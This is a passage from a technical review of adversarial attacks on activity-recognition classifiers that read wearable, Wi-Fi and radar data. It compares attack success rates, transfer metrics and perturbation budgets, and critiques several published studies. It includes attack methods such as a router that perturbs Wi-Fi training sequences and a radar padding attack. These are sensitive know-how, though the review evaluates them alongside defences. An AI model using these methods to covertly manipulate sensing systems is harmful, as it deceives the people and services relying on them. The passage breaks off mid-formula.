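The attacker has accurate information about the target model, so this is not a transfer attack. However, the attacker lacks the current chest and wrist readings, and uses a second network to estimate them from the ankle readings while training G. Kurniawan and colleagues varied the attacker's knowledge by training this second network on data from either five people or three. They compared both versions with an attacker who could train G on real readings from all the devices.

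With real readings for training, more than half the attacks succeeded even for the hardest pair of activities. Fewer succeeded with the five-person estimator, and fewer still with the three-person one. Some attacks hardly needed the missing information. Raised arms could still pass as walking with the weakest estimator, because the misclassification came mostly from the altered ankle readings, but attempts to pass them off as jogging or jumping mostly failed. These estimates may be better than a real attacker's, because the estimator was trained on recordings of people who had also supplied training data for the target.

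A follow-up from the same group, *Detection of Sensors Used for Adversarial Examples against Machine Learning Models* (2023), tested all three devices, again with a known target model. The attacker trained the generator on data from eight people and attacked data from two others. An attack counted as successful if the probability of the chosen activity exceeded 0.6. The averages below give equal weight to each of the 132 combinations of true and chosen activity.

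| Device the attacker controls | Numbers altered per time step | Average success | Combinations with no success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ankle | 9 | 83% | 17 |
| Wrist | 9 | 53% | 48 |
| Chest | 5 | 43% | 64 |

The chest device may do worse partly because it supplies fewer numbers, but that can't explain the gap between ankle and wrist. That gap more likely exists because the ankle carries more information about these activities. In the 2022 study, a classifier using only the ankle device recognized at least 88% of the windows of every activity, while one using only the wrist device recognized 53% of walking windows.

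Success rates also varied widely between activities, which the averages don't show. Every attempt to get walking classified as sitting succeeded, whichever device the attacker controlled. Attempts to get walking classified as standing succeeded 60% of the time from the wrist but never from the ankle or the chest. Most of the reported rates are multiples of 10%, which suggests only a few attempts per combination, so small differences between rates mean little.

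When an attacker controls only some of the devices, the others still record the real activity, which can expose the attack. The follow-up's defence removes each device's data in turn, classifies the rest, and flags a device if removing it makes the originally predicted activity much less likely. With suitable settings, it missed fewer than 3% of successful attacks and raised false alarms on no more than 6% of clean inputs. The defence is weaker when the remaining devices' data doesn't distinguish the real activity from the faked one. When the attacker used the wrist device to make standing look like sitting, the defence identified that device only 79% of the time.

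### A router that hides what people are doing

The "attacker" in GRAW, the Wi-Fi system of Kim and colleagues, is the household's own router, which has no information about the classifier in the spying device. Kim and colleagues compare this with the information that six earlier systems require, such as the target's sampling rate or the duration of an activity.

| System | Where it acts | Target classifier | Window, duration and sampling rate |
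|---|---|---|---|
| AAEN, ADG, WiCAM, Universal | Classifier's training or input | Needed | Needed |
| IS-WARS | Transmitted signal | Needed | Needed |
| C&W | Transmitted signal | Not needed | Needed |
| GRAW | Transmitted signal | Not needed | Not needed |

The comparison may be a little unfair to WiCAM. It lists WiCAM as needing the target classifier, but Kim and colleagues elsewhere describe it as using a surrogate model. The more important difference is where the systems act. The first four require access inside the spying device, and someone with that access could probably switch the spying off.

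GRAW alters the known sequence that the router sends at the start of each packet. The receiver divides the signal it receives by the original sequence and treats the result as the effect of the room. If the room multiplies the signal by h and the router sends x + b instead of x, the receiver's estimate of h is h(x + b)/x. With x = 1, h = 0.8 and b = 0.25, the estimate is 1.0 instead of 0.8.

A receiver with several antennas reduces the router's freedom. Suppose the channel values at two antennas are (0.8, 0.4), and the computed perturbation would change them by (0.2, −0.1). One altered sequence reaches both antennas, so the router can only scale both values by the same factor. GRAW chooses the closest change it can make:

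b = x(h · a)/‖h‖² = (0.16 − 0.04)/0.8 = 0.15

Here h is the pair of channel values and a is the desired change. The actual change is (0.12, 0.06), so the second value moves in the wrong direction. In tests, performance was less than 2 decibels worse with this restriction than with a hypothetical router that could send each antenna its own sequence.

The router also has to act before an activity is over. Kim and colleagues first trained a source model, a recurrent network that reads a sequence in both directions, on labelled Wi-Fi recordings. They then used the model's gradients to compute a perturbation for each complete recording. These reference perturbations can't be used live, because computing them requires a recording of the whole activity.

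They then trained a small generator to imitate the references, using as input the five most recent channel estimates, about a tenth of a second of data. They trained a second network alongside it to distinguish the generator's perturbations from the references, and trained the generator to make the two harder to tell apart. This method, generative adversarial imitation learning, needs no feedback from the target. During the attack, the router estimates the channel from packets it receives. These estimates match what the device measures as long as the packets are no more than about 20 milliseconds apart.

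The generator's perturbations have an unexpected advantage over the reference perturbations they imitate. The references concentrate their power on the moments that most affect the source model's output, and a target with a different window may never use those moments. The generator has no access to the upcoming signal, so it spreads its power more evenly, and the attack works no matter when the target's window begins.

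Kim and colleagues tested GRAW on seven classifiers, using two public datasets and their own recordings of six volunteers.

| Target classifier | Input | Window |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way recurrent network, same design as the source | Channel estimates | Variable |
| Recurrent network | Channel estimates | 2 s |
| Recurrent network with attention | Channel estimates | 2 s |
| Convolutional and recurrent network | Channel estimates | 1.6 s |
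| Random forest | Statistical features | 1.6 s |
| Convolutional network | Frequencies over time | Variable |
| Transformer | Frequencies over time | 2 s |

GRAW was the only method acting on the transmitted signal that reduced all seven classifiers to random guessing. The success ratio is the share of a classifier's clean accuracy that the attack removes, so 50% means that accuracy has halved. At equal strength, GRAW's success ratio was up to 76.7% higher than that of other methods acting on the transmitted signal. To reach success ratios of 50% and 80%, GRAW needed at most 1.9 decibels more power than attacks that alter the classifier's input directly.

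The live test used software-defined radios, which let researchers control the transmitted signal in detail. The generator used 0.6 of the 20 milliseconds available for each update. Strengthening the perturbation from 4 to 3 decibels below the signal cut the share of packets that arrived intact from 99.7% to 96.3%. Reducing the model's accuracy to random guessing took a perturbation only 2 decibels below the signal. At that strength, reliable communication depended on using the extra antennas for robustness instead of speed. These perturbations are not subtle, since even at 4 decibels below the signal they have about 40% of its power. The need to keep the network usable limits how strong they can be.

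The router's owner needs labelled Wi-Fi recordings of the activities to be hidden, although Kim and colleagues call the attack "zero-knowledge". In most of the tests, source and target used the same dataset, and so shared rooms and activity labels. The design also relies on users telling the router when they are active. Ordinary Wi-Fi chips don't let software alter the sequence, so manufacturers would have to build GRAW in.

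GRAW's protection varied with the activity and the defence. Against one classifier, a perturbation 3 decibels below the signal reduced accuracy on falls almost to zero but reduced accuracy on running much less. Because GRAW can't yet avoid disrupting legitimate devices, a household that relied on Wi-Fi to detect falls might lose that service. A defence that filters the input using principal component analysis, which keeps the main patterns in the data, weakened GRAW considerably.

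### Replaying a recording

An attacker who can replace whole windows doesn't seem to need adversarial examples. To make a tracker output "sitting" while its owner walks, the attacker could send it a recording of someone sitting, without using gradients or a source model. If the target correctly labels 90% of such recordings, the replay succeeds about 90% of the time, a rate many transfer attacks would probably not reach. Wang and colleagues include replayed and spliced motion data among the ways to tamper with a sensor signal.

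An adversarial example may be stealthier than a replay, depending on how the defender checks the signal. A replay consists of real sensor data, so it passes a test for natural-looking motion that a perturbed window might fail. The perturbed window has the advantage when something else depends on the same signal. If the tracker also counts steps, a replay of sitting stops the count, while a small perturbation may change the activity label without stopping it. GRAW's perturbation must meet a similar condition, because the altered packets must still carry the household's data.

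An attacker has a stronger reason to use adversarial examples when they control only some of the sensors. If they control only the ankle sensor, they can replay an ankle recording of sitting, but the chest and wrist sensors will still record walking. The classifier might then output either activity, or a third. Kurniawan and colleagues found that their generator's altered signals did not resemble ordinary data from the chosen activity. The generator had learned which ankle readings, combined with real readings from the other sensors, would push the classifier towards the wrong label. Neither of the group's studies reports how well a simple ankle replay would have worked, so it is unclear how much of the success required a computed perturbation.

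Many attackers also can't replace a signal, only add to it. Sound, for example, adds to an accelerometer's reading of real motion. To turn a walking reading x into a sitting reading s, the attacker would have to predict x and add s − x at every moment. A perturbation that works for a range of walking signals doesn't require predicting x exactly.

Replay is a useful baseline for any experiment that gives the attacker control of complete windows, including Sah and Ghasemzadeh's tests on raw readings. If a targeted attack does no better than replaying a window from the same source dataset, its value depends on keeping the change small, and the threat model should specify who would notice a larger change.

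### Would a real attacker bother?

Attackers often have easier options than replay or adversarial examples. A wearer who wants credit for exercise can give the tracker to a friend who is going for a run. Malware that can rewrite sensor readings may also be able to rewrite the final label. Schneier (2017), in *Acoustic Attack Against Accelerometers*, was not very concerned about sound attacks on fitness trackers, but expected such weaknesses to become critical as devices start acting on their own decisions. Xiao and colleagues also cite researchers who doubt whether laboratory attacks on sensors are practical, or pose much threat to particular applications.

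The usual reply is that security analysis should consider the worst an attacker could do, because a designer can't know which method someone will choose. Ordinary security measures may block the easy methods but leave the harder ones open. Equipment and software also tend to get cheaper, while a sensor may stay in use for years. Sometimes the easy method has an unacceptable side effect. For example, a router could stop Wi-Fi spying by jamming the channel, as an earlier system did, but the household would lose its connection.

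This reply is persuasive for attackers who could carry out the attack if they chose to. It gives less support to tests that allow any change within a budget, because the worst perturbation may be one that nobody could produce. Digital transfer experiments are only partly realistic. They withhold the target's parameters because real attackers seldom have them, but they let the attacker set every number in the window, which real attackers can seldom do. A worst-case test would also give the attacker the parameters, while a realistic one would restrict the changes to what a particular wearer, neighbour or piece of malware could make.

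## What counts as a successful transfer

Sah and Ghasemzadeh measure transfer with a success score:

success score = 100 × Nₜ / N

Nₜ is the number of adversarial examples that fool the target, and N is the number of examples counted. The formula doesn't specify what counts as fooling the target or which examples to include in N. These choices can make the same experiment's score high or low, especially if the target already mislabels many of the attacker's windows.

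### Three ways to count an untargeted success

Let f be the target, x the clean window, x′ the altered window and y the true label.

| Criterion | What counts as a success | Windows counted |
|---|---|---|
| True label | f(x′) ≠ y | All |
| Changed answer | f(x′) ≠ f(x) | All |
| Clean-correct | f(x′) ≠ y | Only those with f(x) = y |

*Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) calls the true-label criterion "corrupted instance" and the changed-answer criterion "prediction change", and notes that papers often don't state which they use. If the target labels every clean window correctly, all three criteria give the same score. Suya and colleagues found that researchers studying image classifiers tacitly rely on this by attacking only correctly labelled images.

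The criteria give different results when the target makes many errors without an attack. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 windows and the target labels only 200 of them correctly before the attack.

| Target's clean answer | Windows | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 200 | 60 become wrong, 140 stay correct |
| Wrong | 800 | 740 keep the same wrong label, 50 get a different wrong label, 10 become correct |

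Under the true-label criterion, 60 + 740 + 50 = 850 of the 1,000 windows count as successes, or 85%. Under the changed-answer criterion, 60 + 50 + 10 = 120 of the 1,000 count, or 12%. Under the clean-correct criterion, 60 of 200 count, or 30%.

Most of the 85% is not due to the attack, because the target model would already mislabel 80% of the clean windows. This can easily happen with sensors. In the wearable tests across sensor positions, the target models labelled only about a fifth of the clean source windows correctly.

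The changed-answer criterion removes that head start, but it counts the ten corrected windows as successes. An attack can also score low on an unreliable target. A broken tracker that outputs "cycling" for every input never changes its answer, so every attack on it scores 0%.

The clean-correct criterion comes closest to measuring the harm an attacker does. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) uses it to separate failures caused by the attack from errors that were already there. Here, however, it leaves only 200 windows, so the 30% has a margin of error of about six percentage points. Those windows may also be unrepresentative. If the target labels nearly everything "walking", most of the windows it classifies correctly will be walking windows, and the score will provide little information about other activities.

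A reader who knows the target's clean accuracy a and its changed-answer score s, both as fractions, can work out limits for the clean-correct score:

(s − (1 − a)) / a ≤ clean-correct score ≤ s / a

The lower limit assumes that the attack changed the answer on every window the target already had wrong, and the upper limit assumes that it changed none of those. In the example, a = 0.2 and s = 0.12, so the lower limit is negative and the clean-correct score could be anything from 0% to 60%, a range too wide to tell us much. The limits are much tighter when the target is usually right.

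### Two definitions of the score, one set of results

The two versions of the wearable study define an untargeted success differently. In the 2020 preprint, Sah and Ghasemzadeh count every example that the target assigns to a wrong class, and they mention no exclusions. In the 2024 journal version, they count examples whose label differs from the "label assigned to clean samples", and exclude samples that the target already misclassified without a perturbation. Yet both versions report identical results for transfer from UCI to MHEALTH, to two decimal places.

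It is very unlikely that these results used the true-label definition. The Carlini-Wagner attack's success score against the target is 0.03%. By a true-label count, a model trained on MHEALTH would have had to label 99.97% of the altered UCI windows correctly, although they came from other people and another device. UCI also includes walking downstairs, which is not an MHEALTH activity. The tests between algorithms support the same conclusion. The support vector machine labelled 76.38% of clean UCI test windows correctly, so a true-label count would be about 24% before any attack, but its score under the Carlini-Wagner attack is 7.57%.

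The exclusion in the journal version doesn't seem to have removed any windows either. All but one of the untargeted percentages in the UCI-to-MHEALTH table match a whole number of windows out of 2,575, if the researchers cut the decimals off after two places. For example, 40.23% is 1,036 windows and 0.03% is one window. Since 2,575 is a quarter of UCI's 10,299 windows, it is probably the whole test set. If "fooled" means that the answer changed, the exclusion has no effect, because the answer for a clean window can't differ from itself.

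Sah and Ghasemzadeh therefore most likely counted changed answers over all test windows in both versions, and the journal text describes the original calculation more accurately. Anyone could check this with the code they released.

On this reading, 0.03% means the attack almost never changed the target's output, whether or not that output was right. The table doesn't give the MHEALTH model's accuracy on clean UCI windows, so a reader can't convert the scores for that model to the clean-correct criterion. The conversion does work for the support vector machine. The basic iterative method scored 84.78% against it, which means the attack fooled the machine on at least 80% of the windows it had originally labelled correctly.

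### Windows already in the chosen class

In a targeted test, any window that the target model already assigns to the attacker's chosen class would count as a success without an attack. Suppose the attacker wants "sitting", and the model gives that label to 300 of 1,000 clean windows. After the attack, it gives the label to 320, of which 290 had it before. Counting all windows gives a success rate of 32%, although the rate would have been 30% with no attack. The attack moved only 30 of the other 700 windows into the chosen class, a success rate of 4.3%.

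The attacker has achieved nothing in those 300 windows, whether or not the people were really sitting. If they were, "sitting" is the correct answer, and if they were walking, the target was already misclassifying them before the attack.

The journal version states this exclusion and the preprint does not, but the preprint's figures already seem to include it. In the targeted UCI-to-MHEALTH results, which are the same in both versions, every success score on the source model matches a whole number of windows out of 2,144. That is 431 fewer than the full 2,575, a reduction of about one sixth, which is roughly the share one of six activities would supply. It is unclear from the figures whether the excluded windows were recorded from people sitting or were labelled "sitting" by the source model. A transfer test should exclude windows based on the target model's predictions on clean inputs, because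 the two models may disagree about a window. The choice doesn't affect this table, since no targeted attack succeeded on the target.

### Controls for a transfer claim

Three comparisons help to establish that an attack transferred. The target model's predictions on unperturbed source windows show how many errors it made before the attack. Its predictions on the same windows with random noise of the same size as the attack show how many errors any disturbance would cause. The success rate on the source model shows whether the attack worked before transfer.

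In *Tiny noise, big mistakes*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) attacked an EEG speller, which lets people type by looking at flashing letters. For one user, the speller chose the right character 91% of the time on clean signals and 92% with random noise. With an adversarial perturbation of the same energy as the noise, it chose the right character only 4% of the time and the attacker's character 95% of the time. This was not a transfer attack, because they computed the perturbation on the speller's own model. But a transfer test also needs to compare the attack with clean signals and random noise of equal energy.

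Random noise used as a control must match the adversarial perturbation in size. For the fast gradient sign method, the fairest control changes every input value by the full ε, up or down at random, as Zhang and Wu did with their EEG classifiers. Noise drawn uniformly from −ε to ε is about 58% as large in Euclidean norm. *PAT* (2024), a study of EEG classifiers, uses noise to test general robustness instead. Its noise reaches one to three times each channel's standard deviation, while its adversarial perturbations are limited to 0.01 to 0.05 times that value, so the noise is not a matched control.

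Random noise also changes direction from one reading to the next much more often than a smooth perturbation does, and these rapid changes may have little effect on a classifier. Researchers could control for this by adding the same perturbation with its sign reversed, which keeps its size and frequencies.

In Sah and Ghasemzadeh's UCI-to-MHEALTH table, the fast gradient sign method's success on the target rises from 0.11% at a budget of 0.1 to 36.15% at 0.9. The table has no noise results, so it is unclear how much of this rise comes from the perturbation's direction and how much from its size. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, warn that large budgets can make ordinary distortion look like transfer. Their remedies include smaller budgets, targeted attacks (whose goal distortion alone rarely achieves), and counting only inputs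 that every model in the comparison gets right.

An attack's success rate on the source helps to interpret a failure on the target. In the targeted UCI-to-MHEALTH tests at a budget of 0.9, both the fast gradient sign method and the Carlini-Wagner attack scored 0% on the target. The fast gradient sign method had scored only 0.55% on the source, so there was almost nothing to transfer. The Carlini-Wagner attack had scored 99.95% on the source, so its 0% on the target is evidence that those examples didn't transfer.

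Some researchers build this control into the score. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) includes a transfer rate that counts only examples that fooled the source. Wang, Zheng and colleagues instead divide an attack's transfer success rate by its success rate when computed directly on the target. If an attack succeeds 30% of the time by transfer and 40% when computed on the target, the ratio is 0.75, which suggests the source was a good stand-in for a fairly robust target.

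An attack can keep improving on the target after it has reached high success on the source. In tests by Suya and colleagues, success on the source models reached 100% almost immediately, while success on the target kept rising. One attack went from below 20% to nearly 80% on the target when they ran it for longer. A low transfer score may therefore mean only that the researchers stopped the attack too early.

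The success rate also depends on how many tries the attacker gets. Mamede and colleagues attacked 60 deepfake detectors with two methods, which had average success rates of 7.21% and 19.52% when using a single source model. When they counted an image as a success if any permitted combination of source and method fooled the target, the average rose to 64.48%, even though they excluded sources that shared the target's basic network design or whose training data contained all the target's manipulated training images. An attacker who can send only one version of each image would need to know in advance which combination would work. That is hard to guess, since *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* (2023) found that even the best source overall was the best choice for only about 60% of images.

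The choice of inputs can have a similar effect. *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (2021) separates "fragile" images from hard ones by testing them with non-adversarial perturbations. A comparison of two targets is therefore fairer if it uses the same windows for both.

### How large is a small perturbation?

Sah and Ghasemzadeh's perturbation budget of 0.5 is 25% of the range of their scaled wearable data, and their largest, 0.9, is 45%. Even the smallest wearable budget, 0.1, is 5% of the range, about three times the 4/255 (1.6%) that Wang, Zheng and colleagues prefer for images. They consider 16/255, about 6%, relatively large.

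These percentages don't show which change is easier to notice, and physical units may be more helpful. If the data ran from −20 to 20 m/s², a change of 0.5 would be 10 m/s², slightly more than gravity. A phone at the waist registers gravity along a different axis when its owner lies down, so a change this large could erase the difference between lying and standing. The label might then be wrong because the window no longer describes the original activity.

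Calling a perturbation "small" requires evidence beyond the attack's budget. Researchers could compare the perturbation with the normal variation between windows of the same activity, or test whether a detector can identify the altered windows. *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations* (2025) gives every attack the same budget of 0.25 and measures imperceptibility separately. Its own attack produced perturbations about 17.4% smaller in l2 norm than those of leading alternatives, with comparable success.

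### Budgets in decibels

Wireless researchers often state a budget as a signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the perturbation with the signal it alters. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes convert a ratio in decibels to relative size as follows:

‖δ‖₂ / ‖x‖₂ = 10^(−SNR/20)

A higher number of decibels means a weaker attack. At 20 decibels, the perturbation is 10^(−1) = 10% of the signal's size, and at 5 decibels, it is 10^(−0.25), or about 56%. Power is proportional to the square of size, so these perturbations have 1% and 32% of the signal's power. The table also lists the average success of transfer attacks using these perturbations on Wi-Fi activity recognition.

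| Signal-to-noise ratio | Size relative to signal | Success, laboratory data | Success, data from everyday settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 dB | 1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 20 dB | 10% | 2.1% | 3.6% |
| 10 dB | 32% | 7.7% | 13.0% |
| 5 dB | 56% | 14.5% | 22.1% |

The wearable budgets limit the change to each number, so converting them to a signal-to-noise ratio requires the l2 size of the window. If an attack changes all 384 numbers by ε, the perturbation has an l2 size of ε√384. The scaled window has an l2 size of at most √384, which it reaches only if every reading is −1 or 1. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore at most 20 · log₁₀(1/ε).

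| Wearable budget | Share of the full range | Highest possible signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 20 dB |
| 0.25 | 12.5% | 12 dB |
| 0.5 | 25% | 6 dB |
| 0.9 | 45% | 0.9 dB |

Real windows are smaller than this maximum. If the readings have a root-mean-square value of 0.4, a full change of 0.5 is 25% larger than the signal. A wearable attack that uses its whole budget of 0.5 is therefore likely to be stronger, relative to the signal, than the strongest Wi-Fi attack in the table. Clipping values to [−1, 1] reduces the change somewhat, and methods such as the Carlini-Wagner attack may make much smaller changes.

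Decibel figures also depend on what counts as the signal and the period over which it is measured. Suppose a phone registers a constant 1 g of gravity and 0.2 g of movement, and the attacker adds 0.1 g. The ratio of signal to perturbation is about 20 decibels if the signal includes gravity, but only about 6 if it includes just the movement that distinguishes walking from standing. In the speller experiment, Zhang and colleagues perturbed only parts of each recording. The ratio was 20.8 decibels over those parts, where the perturbation was about 9% of the signal's size, and 25.8 over the whole recording, where it was about 5%.

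## Transfer between models and between groups of people

Adversarial examples computed on one kind of activity classifier often fool other kinds, at least when any wrong label counts as a success. Sah and Ghasemzadeh computed examples on a neural network and used them to attack five other classifiers. All six were trained on the same data and used the same 45 features, and the perturbation budget was 0.5.

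### Six classifiers that share their features

The table gives success scores for the basic iterative method and the Carlini-Wagner attack on two of the datasets. In the targeted tests, the target label was "sitting".

| Classifier | UCI, iterative | UCI, iterative, targeted | UCI, Carlini-Wagner | Daily Log, iterative | Daily Log, iterative, targeted | Daily Log, Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
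| Neural network (source) | 99.81% | 99.32% | 100% | 89.41% | 92.29% | 99.98% |
| Support vector machine | 84.78% | 35.00% | 7.57% | 52.11% | 0.09% | 2.80% |
| Logistic regression | 84.12% | 40.02% | 15.15% | 54.93% | 4.32% | 6.13% |
| Nearest neighbours | 86.33% | 27.56% | 7.11% | 51.67% | 4.03% | 4.26% |
| Random forest | 89.79% | 41.59% | 30.41% | 55.29% | 4.41% | 11.97% |
| Decision tree | 85.98% | 25.01% | 43.69% | 79.92% | 6.11% | 50.79% |

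On UCI, the untargeted iterative attack changed at least 84% of every target model's predictions. An attack could reach a similar score just by making the windows unrecognizable. UCI has six activities in roughly equal numbers, so a target that gave every altered window the same label would change about five sixths of its predictions, or 83%. A perturbation this large might well have this effect, and there is no random-noise comparison to rule it out.

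Targeted scores are better evidence that the attacker can choose the target model's output. On UCI, the iterative method scored 25% to 42%, and adding momentum raised its score on logistic regression to 69%. The same combination scored 77% on MHEALTH, the highest targeted score in these tests. But on Daily Log, the support vector machine labelled fewer than one in a thousand targeted examples "sitting", although untargeted attacks changed about half its predictions. It had labelled 88% of the clean windows correctly, so the untargeted attack must have made it mislabel between 45% and 59% of those.

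Sah and Ghasemzadeh suspect that attacks transferred less well on Daily Log because people recorded it during everyday life and nobody filtered out the noise. They think this may lead different algorithms to learn different patterns. Their explanation is plausible, but the datasets also differ in other ways. Filtering the Daily Log recordings and repeating the attack would show how much the noise matters.

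They also describe the decision tree, the nearest-neighbour classifier and the random forest as more robust to targeted attacks on UCI and MHEALTH. The random forest's score of only 5.18% on MHEALTH fits this description, but its 41.59% on UCI does not, since it was the highest score of any target under the iterative attack.

An attack that worked better on the source model did not always work better on the targets. On Daily Log, the single-step fast gradient sign method changed fewer of the source's predictions than the iterative method did (78% against 89%), but it did better on all five targets. Against the support vector machine, for example, it scored 70.65%, compared with 52.11% for the iterative method. The single step moves every feature with a nonzero gradient by the full 0.5, unless the feature reaches the end of its range. The iterative method can reverse direction as the source's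 gradient changes, so some features may end up closer to where they started. Its path also follows details of the source's decision boundary that other classifiers may not share.

### Why the smallest perturbations rarely transfer

The Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded against the source model almost every time but changed only 7.57% of the support vector machine's predictions on UCI. The attack uses the smallest change to the input that works on the source model, so even a small difference between the source and target models can make it fail on the target.

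The three-number activity classifier from earlier shows how narrowly a transfer attack can fail. It computes 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ and gives the reading (0.2, 0.1, −0.2) a score of 0.2, which means "walking". The smallest change, in Euclidean distance, that brings the score to zero and flips the label to "sitting" is about (−0.076, 0.038, −0.019). A second model with weights (1.5, −0.5, 0.5) gives the original reading a score of 0.15. The same change lowers this score by 0.143, leaving 0.007, so the second model still outputs "walking". Making the change 10% larger would cause both models to output "sitting".

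An attacker can set a safety margin with κ (kappa), a parameter of the Carlini-Wagner attack. The attack then searches until the source model's score for the chosen class exceeds every other class's score by κ. This requires a larger perturbation but places the example further inside the wrong class. Sah and Ghasemzadeh don't list a value of κ among their attack settings.

The decision tree is an exception: Carlini-Wagner examples changed 44% of its predictions on UCI and 51% on Daily Log. A tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold, so a tiny change can send a window down another branch. This tree labelled every UCI training window correctly but only 73% of test windows, which suggests that many of its thresholds fit individual training windows, so it may react to almost any small change. The random forest, which combines 100 trees, was less sensitive.

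Sah and Ghasemzadeh also tried other classifiers as the source on UCI. Examples from the nearest-neighbour classifier transferred about as well as those from the neural network, changing between 77% and 90% of the other classifiers' answers. Examples from the decision tree fooled the tree itself about 40% of the time and transferred poorly. They conclude that the nearest-neighbour classifier is more vulnerable and produces more transferable examples. But they attacked the nearest-neighbour classifier with the fast gradient sign method, whereas one of their two attacks on the tree looked for the closest point with a different label. The poor transfer from the tree may therefore have the same cause as the poor transfer of Carlini-Wagner examples.

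All these results apply to an attacker who can edit the 45 features directly, and the altered features may not match any real signal. An attacker who can change only the sensor readings could compute gradients through the feature calculations to choose the changes, but the success rate could be quite different.

### Training on different people

In the tests of transfer between people, the source and target networks had the same architecture but were trained on data from different groups of volunteers. The table shows both networks' accuracy on clean windows from each group.

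| Dataset | People in source and target groups | Source model, own group | Source model, target's group | Target model, source's group | Target model, own group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI | 15 and 15 | 81.5% | 61.4% | 62.4% | 85.6% |
| MHEALTH | 5 and 5 | 99.7% | 66.6% | 81.4% | 99.7% |
| Daily Log | 3 and 4 | 81.7% | 25.3% | 34.1% | 86.1% |

An attacker who alters the source group's windows needs to know how accurately the target model labels those windows when they are clean. On Daily Log, the target model mislabelled two thirds of the clean windows, so an attack could turn a correct label into a wrong one on only the remaining third. Differences in where the men carried their phones may explain part of the poor accuracy.

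Untargeted examples transferred well on all three datasets, though less well on Daily Log. Targeted examples mostly failed, and none succeeded on Daily Log at any budget from 0.1 to 0.9. Sah and Ghasemzadeh attribute the targeted failures to individual differences in movement, and infer that personalizing a model would protect it against transfer attacks.

The evidence for this advice is weak. Targeted attacks on Daily Log also had little success between algorithms, even when the source and target were trained on data from the same people, so something other than individual differences can make these attacks fail. The experiment also didn't train any model on a single person's data. The success of untargeted attacks suggests that an attacker might still easily cause a personalized tracker to output some wrong label.

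### Radar: separating people from network design

Targeted attacks can transfer between models trained on different people. In *Investigating the significance of adversarial attacks and their relation to interpretability*, Ozbulak, Vandersmissen and colleagues (2021) tested these attacks on radar systems that recognize six hand gestures, such as swiping left or giving a thumbs up. The radar turns each gesture into a sequence of images that show the distance and speed of moving objects. The dataset has 2,347 recordings of nine people.

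They split the people into training groups of four and five, then trained three network designs on each group. The small convolutional network has about 650,000 parameters. ResNeXt, a much deeper convolutional network, has 8.1 million, and a third network, which adds a recurrent layer to track changes over time, has 17.8 million. This let them test three black-box attackers:

- one who knows the target's design but has recordings of other people
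- one who has the target's training data but uses another design
- one who has neither the design nor the training data, but has similar recordings and a comparable network

The table shows the success rates of the iterative method and of a "padding" attack that leaves the gesture unchanged. Each rate comes from 1,000 attempts. When the design and the people are both the same, the source and target are the same model, so the attack is white-box.

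| Source → target | Iterative, same people | Iterative, other people | Padding, same people | Padding, other people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small → small | 100% | 79% | 84% | 68% |
| ResNeXt → ResNeXt | 100% | 35% | 74% | 51% |
| Recurrent → recurrent | 100% | 13% | 78% | 73% |
| Small → ResNeXt | 35% | 30% | 48% | 41% |
| ResNeXt → small | 28% | 19% | 28% | 25% |
| Small → recurrent | 35% | 26% | 57% | 37% |
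| ResNeXt → recurrent | 38% | 24% | 63% | 33% |

When the designs already differed, changing the people as well lowered the iterative attack's success by only 5 to 14 percentage points. Both rates in this comparison come from transfer between separate networks, a control that the wearable study lacks. When the people already differed, changing the design as well lowered success by about 50 points for attacks built on the small network and by 11 to 16 points for those built on ResNeXt. Not knowing the network design therefore reduced the attack's success more here than not having the right people's data, although groups of four and five can't represent everyone.

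The low rates for the larger networks are partly due to a time limit. Ozbulak and colleagues gave the attacker one second per recording, to represent an attack on a live system. That allowed about 200 iterative steps on the small network and fewer on the larger, slower ones. The limit also hurt the Carlini-Wagner attack, which needs more computation per step. With its safety margin, κ, set to 20, that attack succeeded 54% of the time between small networks trained on different people, and 18% to 23% of the time when the networks also differed in design. The gap between these rates and the iterative method's is much smaller than in the wearable study. A safety margin should narrow that gap, but the two studies differ in too many ways to attribute the difference to the margin alone.

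The experiment probably gave the attacker some feedback from the target. On the small network, the iterative method's successful white-box perturbations had a median l2 size of 0.79, while those that transferred to a network of the same design trained on other people had a median of 2.27, so the attack must have continued after it had fooled the source. Ozbulak and colleagues use these sizes to estimate the smallest change that alters a model's prediction, so they may have checked the target during the attack. None of their threat models includes this access.

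The two training groups together include all nine people, so any recording new to the source model came from someone in the other group, and the target had trained on it. Models tend to be more confident about their training examples, so the rates for other people may be lower than an attacker would get on new gestures.

### Altering only the padding

The radar networks need exactly 50 frames, so the system pads shorter recordings with copies of a typical frame. The padding attack changes only these copies. At each step, it adjusts the three padding frames it has changed least so far, which spreads the perturbation over the whole padding. The attacker computes the pattern in advance and reuses it, so the one-second limit no longer matters.

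The padding attack did better than the iterative method in most of the black-box tests, most noticeably between recurrent networks trained on different people, where success rose from 13% to 73%. This doesn't show that padding is the weaker point, because the padding perturbations were generally larger and the iterative method had a time limit. Gestures that fill all 50 frames are immune to the attack because they have no padding. Drumming and shaking last about three seconds on average and often leave little or no padding, whereas swipes last about 1.6 seconds.

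An attacker would need to know how the system pads its recordings, which a threat model covering only data and architecture would leave out. The attacker would also need access after the padding step. If the server adds the padding, someone interfering with the radar or its link to the server could not change the padding frames. A designer might remove the weakness by having the network ignore padding.

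### Wi-Fi: transfer under physical constraints

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes found much weaker transfer in their Wi-Fi benchmark, released in November 2025 and revised in 2026. The benchmark has two activity datasets and two for identifying people. In each pair, one dataset comes from a laboratory and the other from everyday settings. They tested transfer between five network designs, with the source and target models trained on the same data.

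They also ran every attack with and without physical constraints. At each step, the constrained version reshapes the perturbation δ:

Π(δ) = Π_budget(Π_antennas(Π_time(Π_frequency(δ))))

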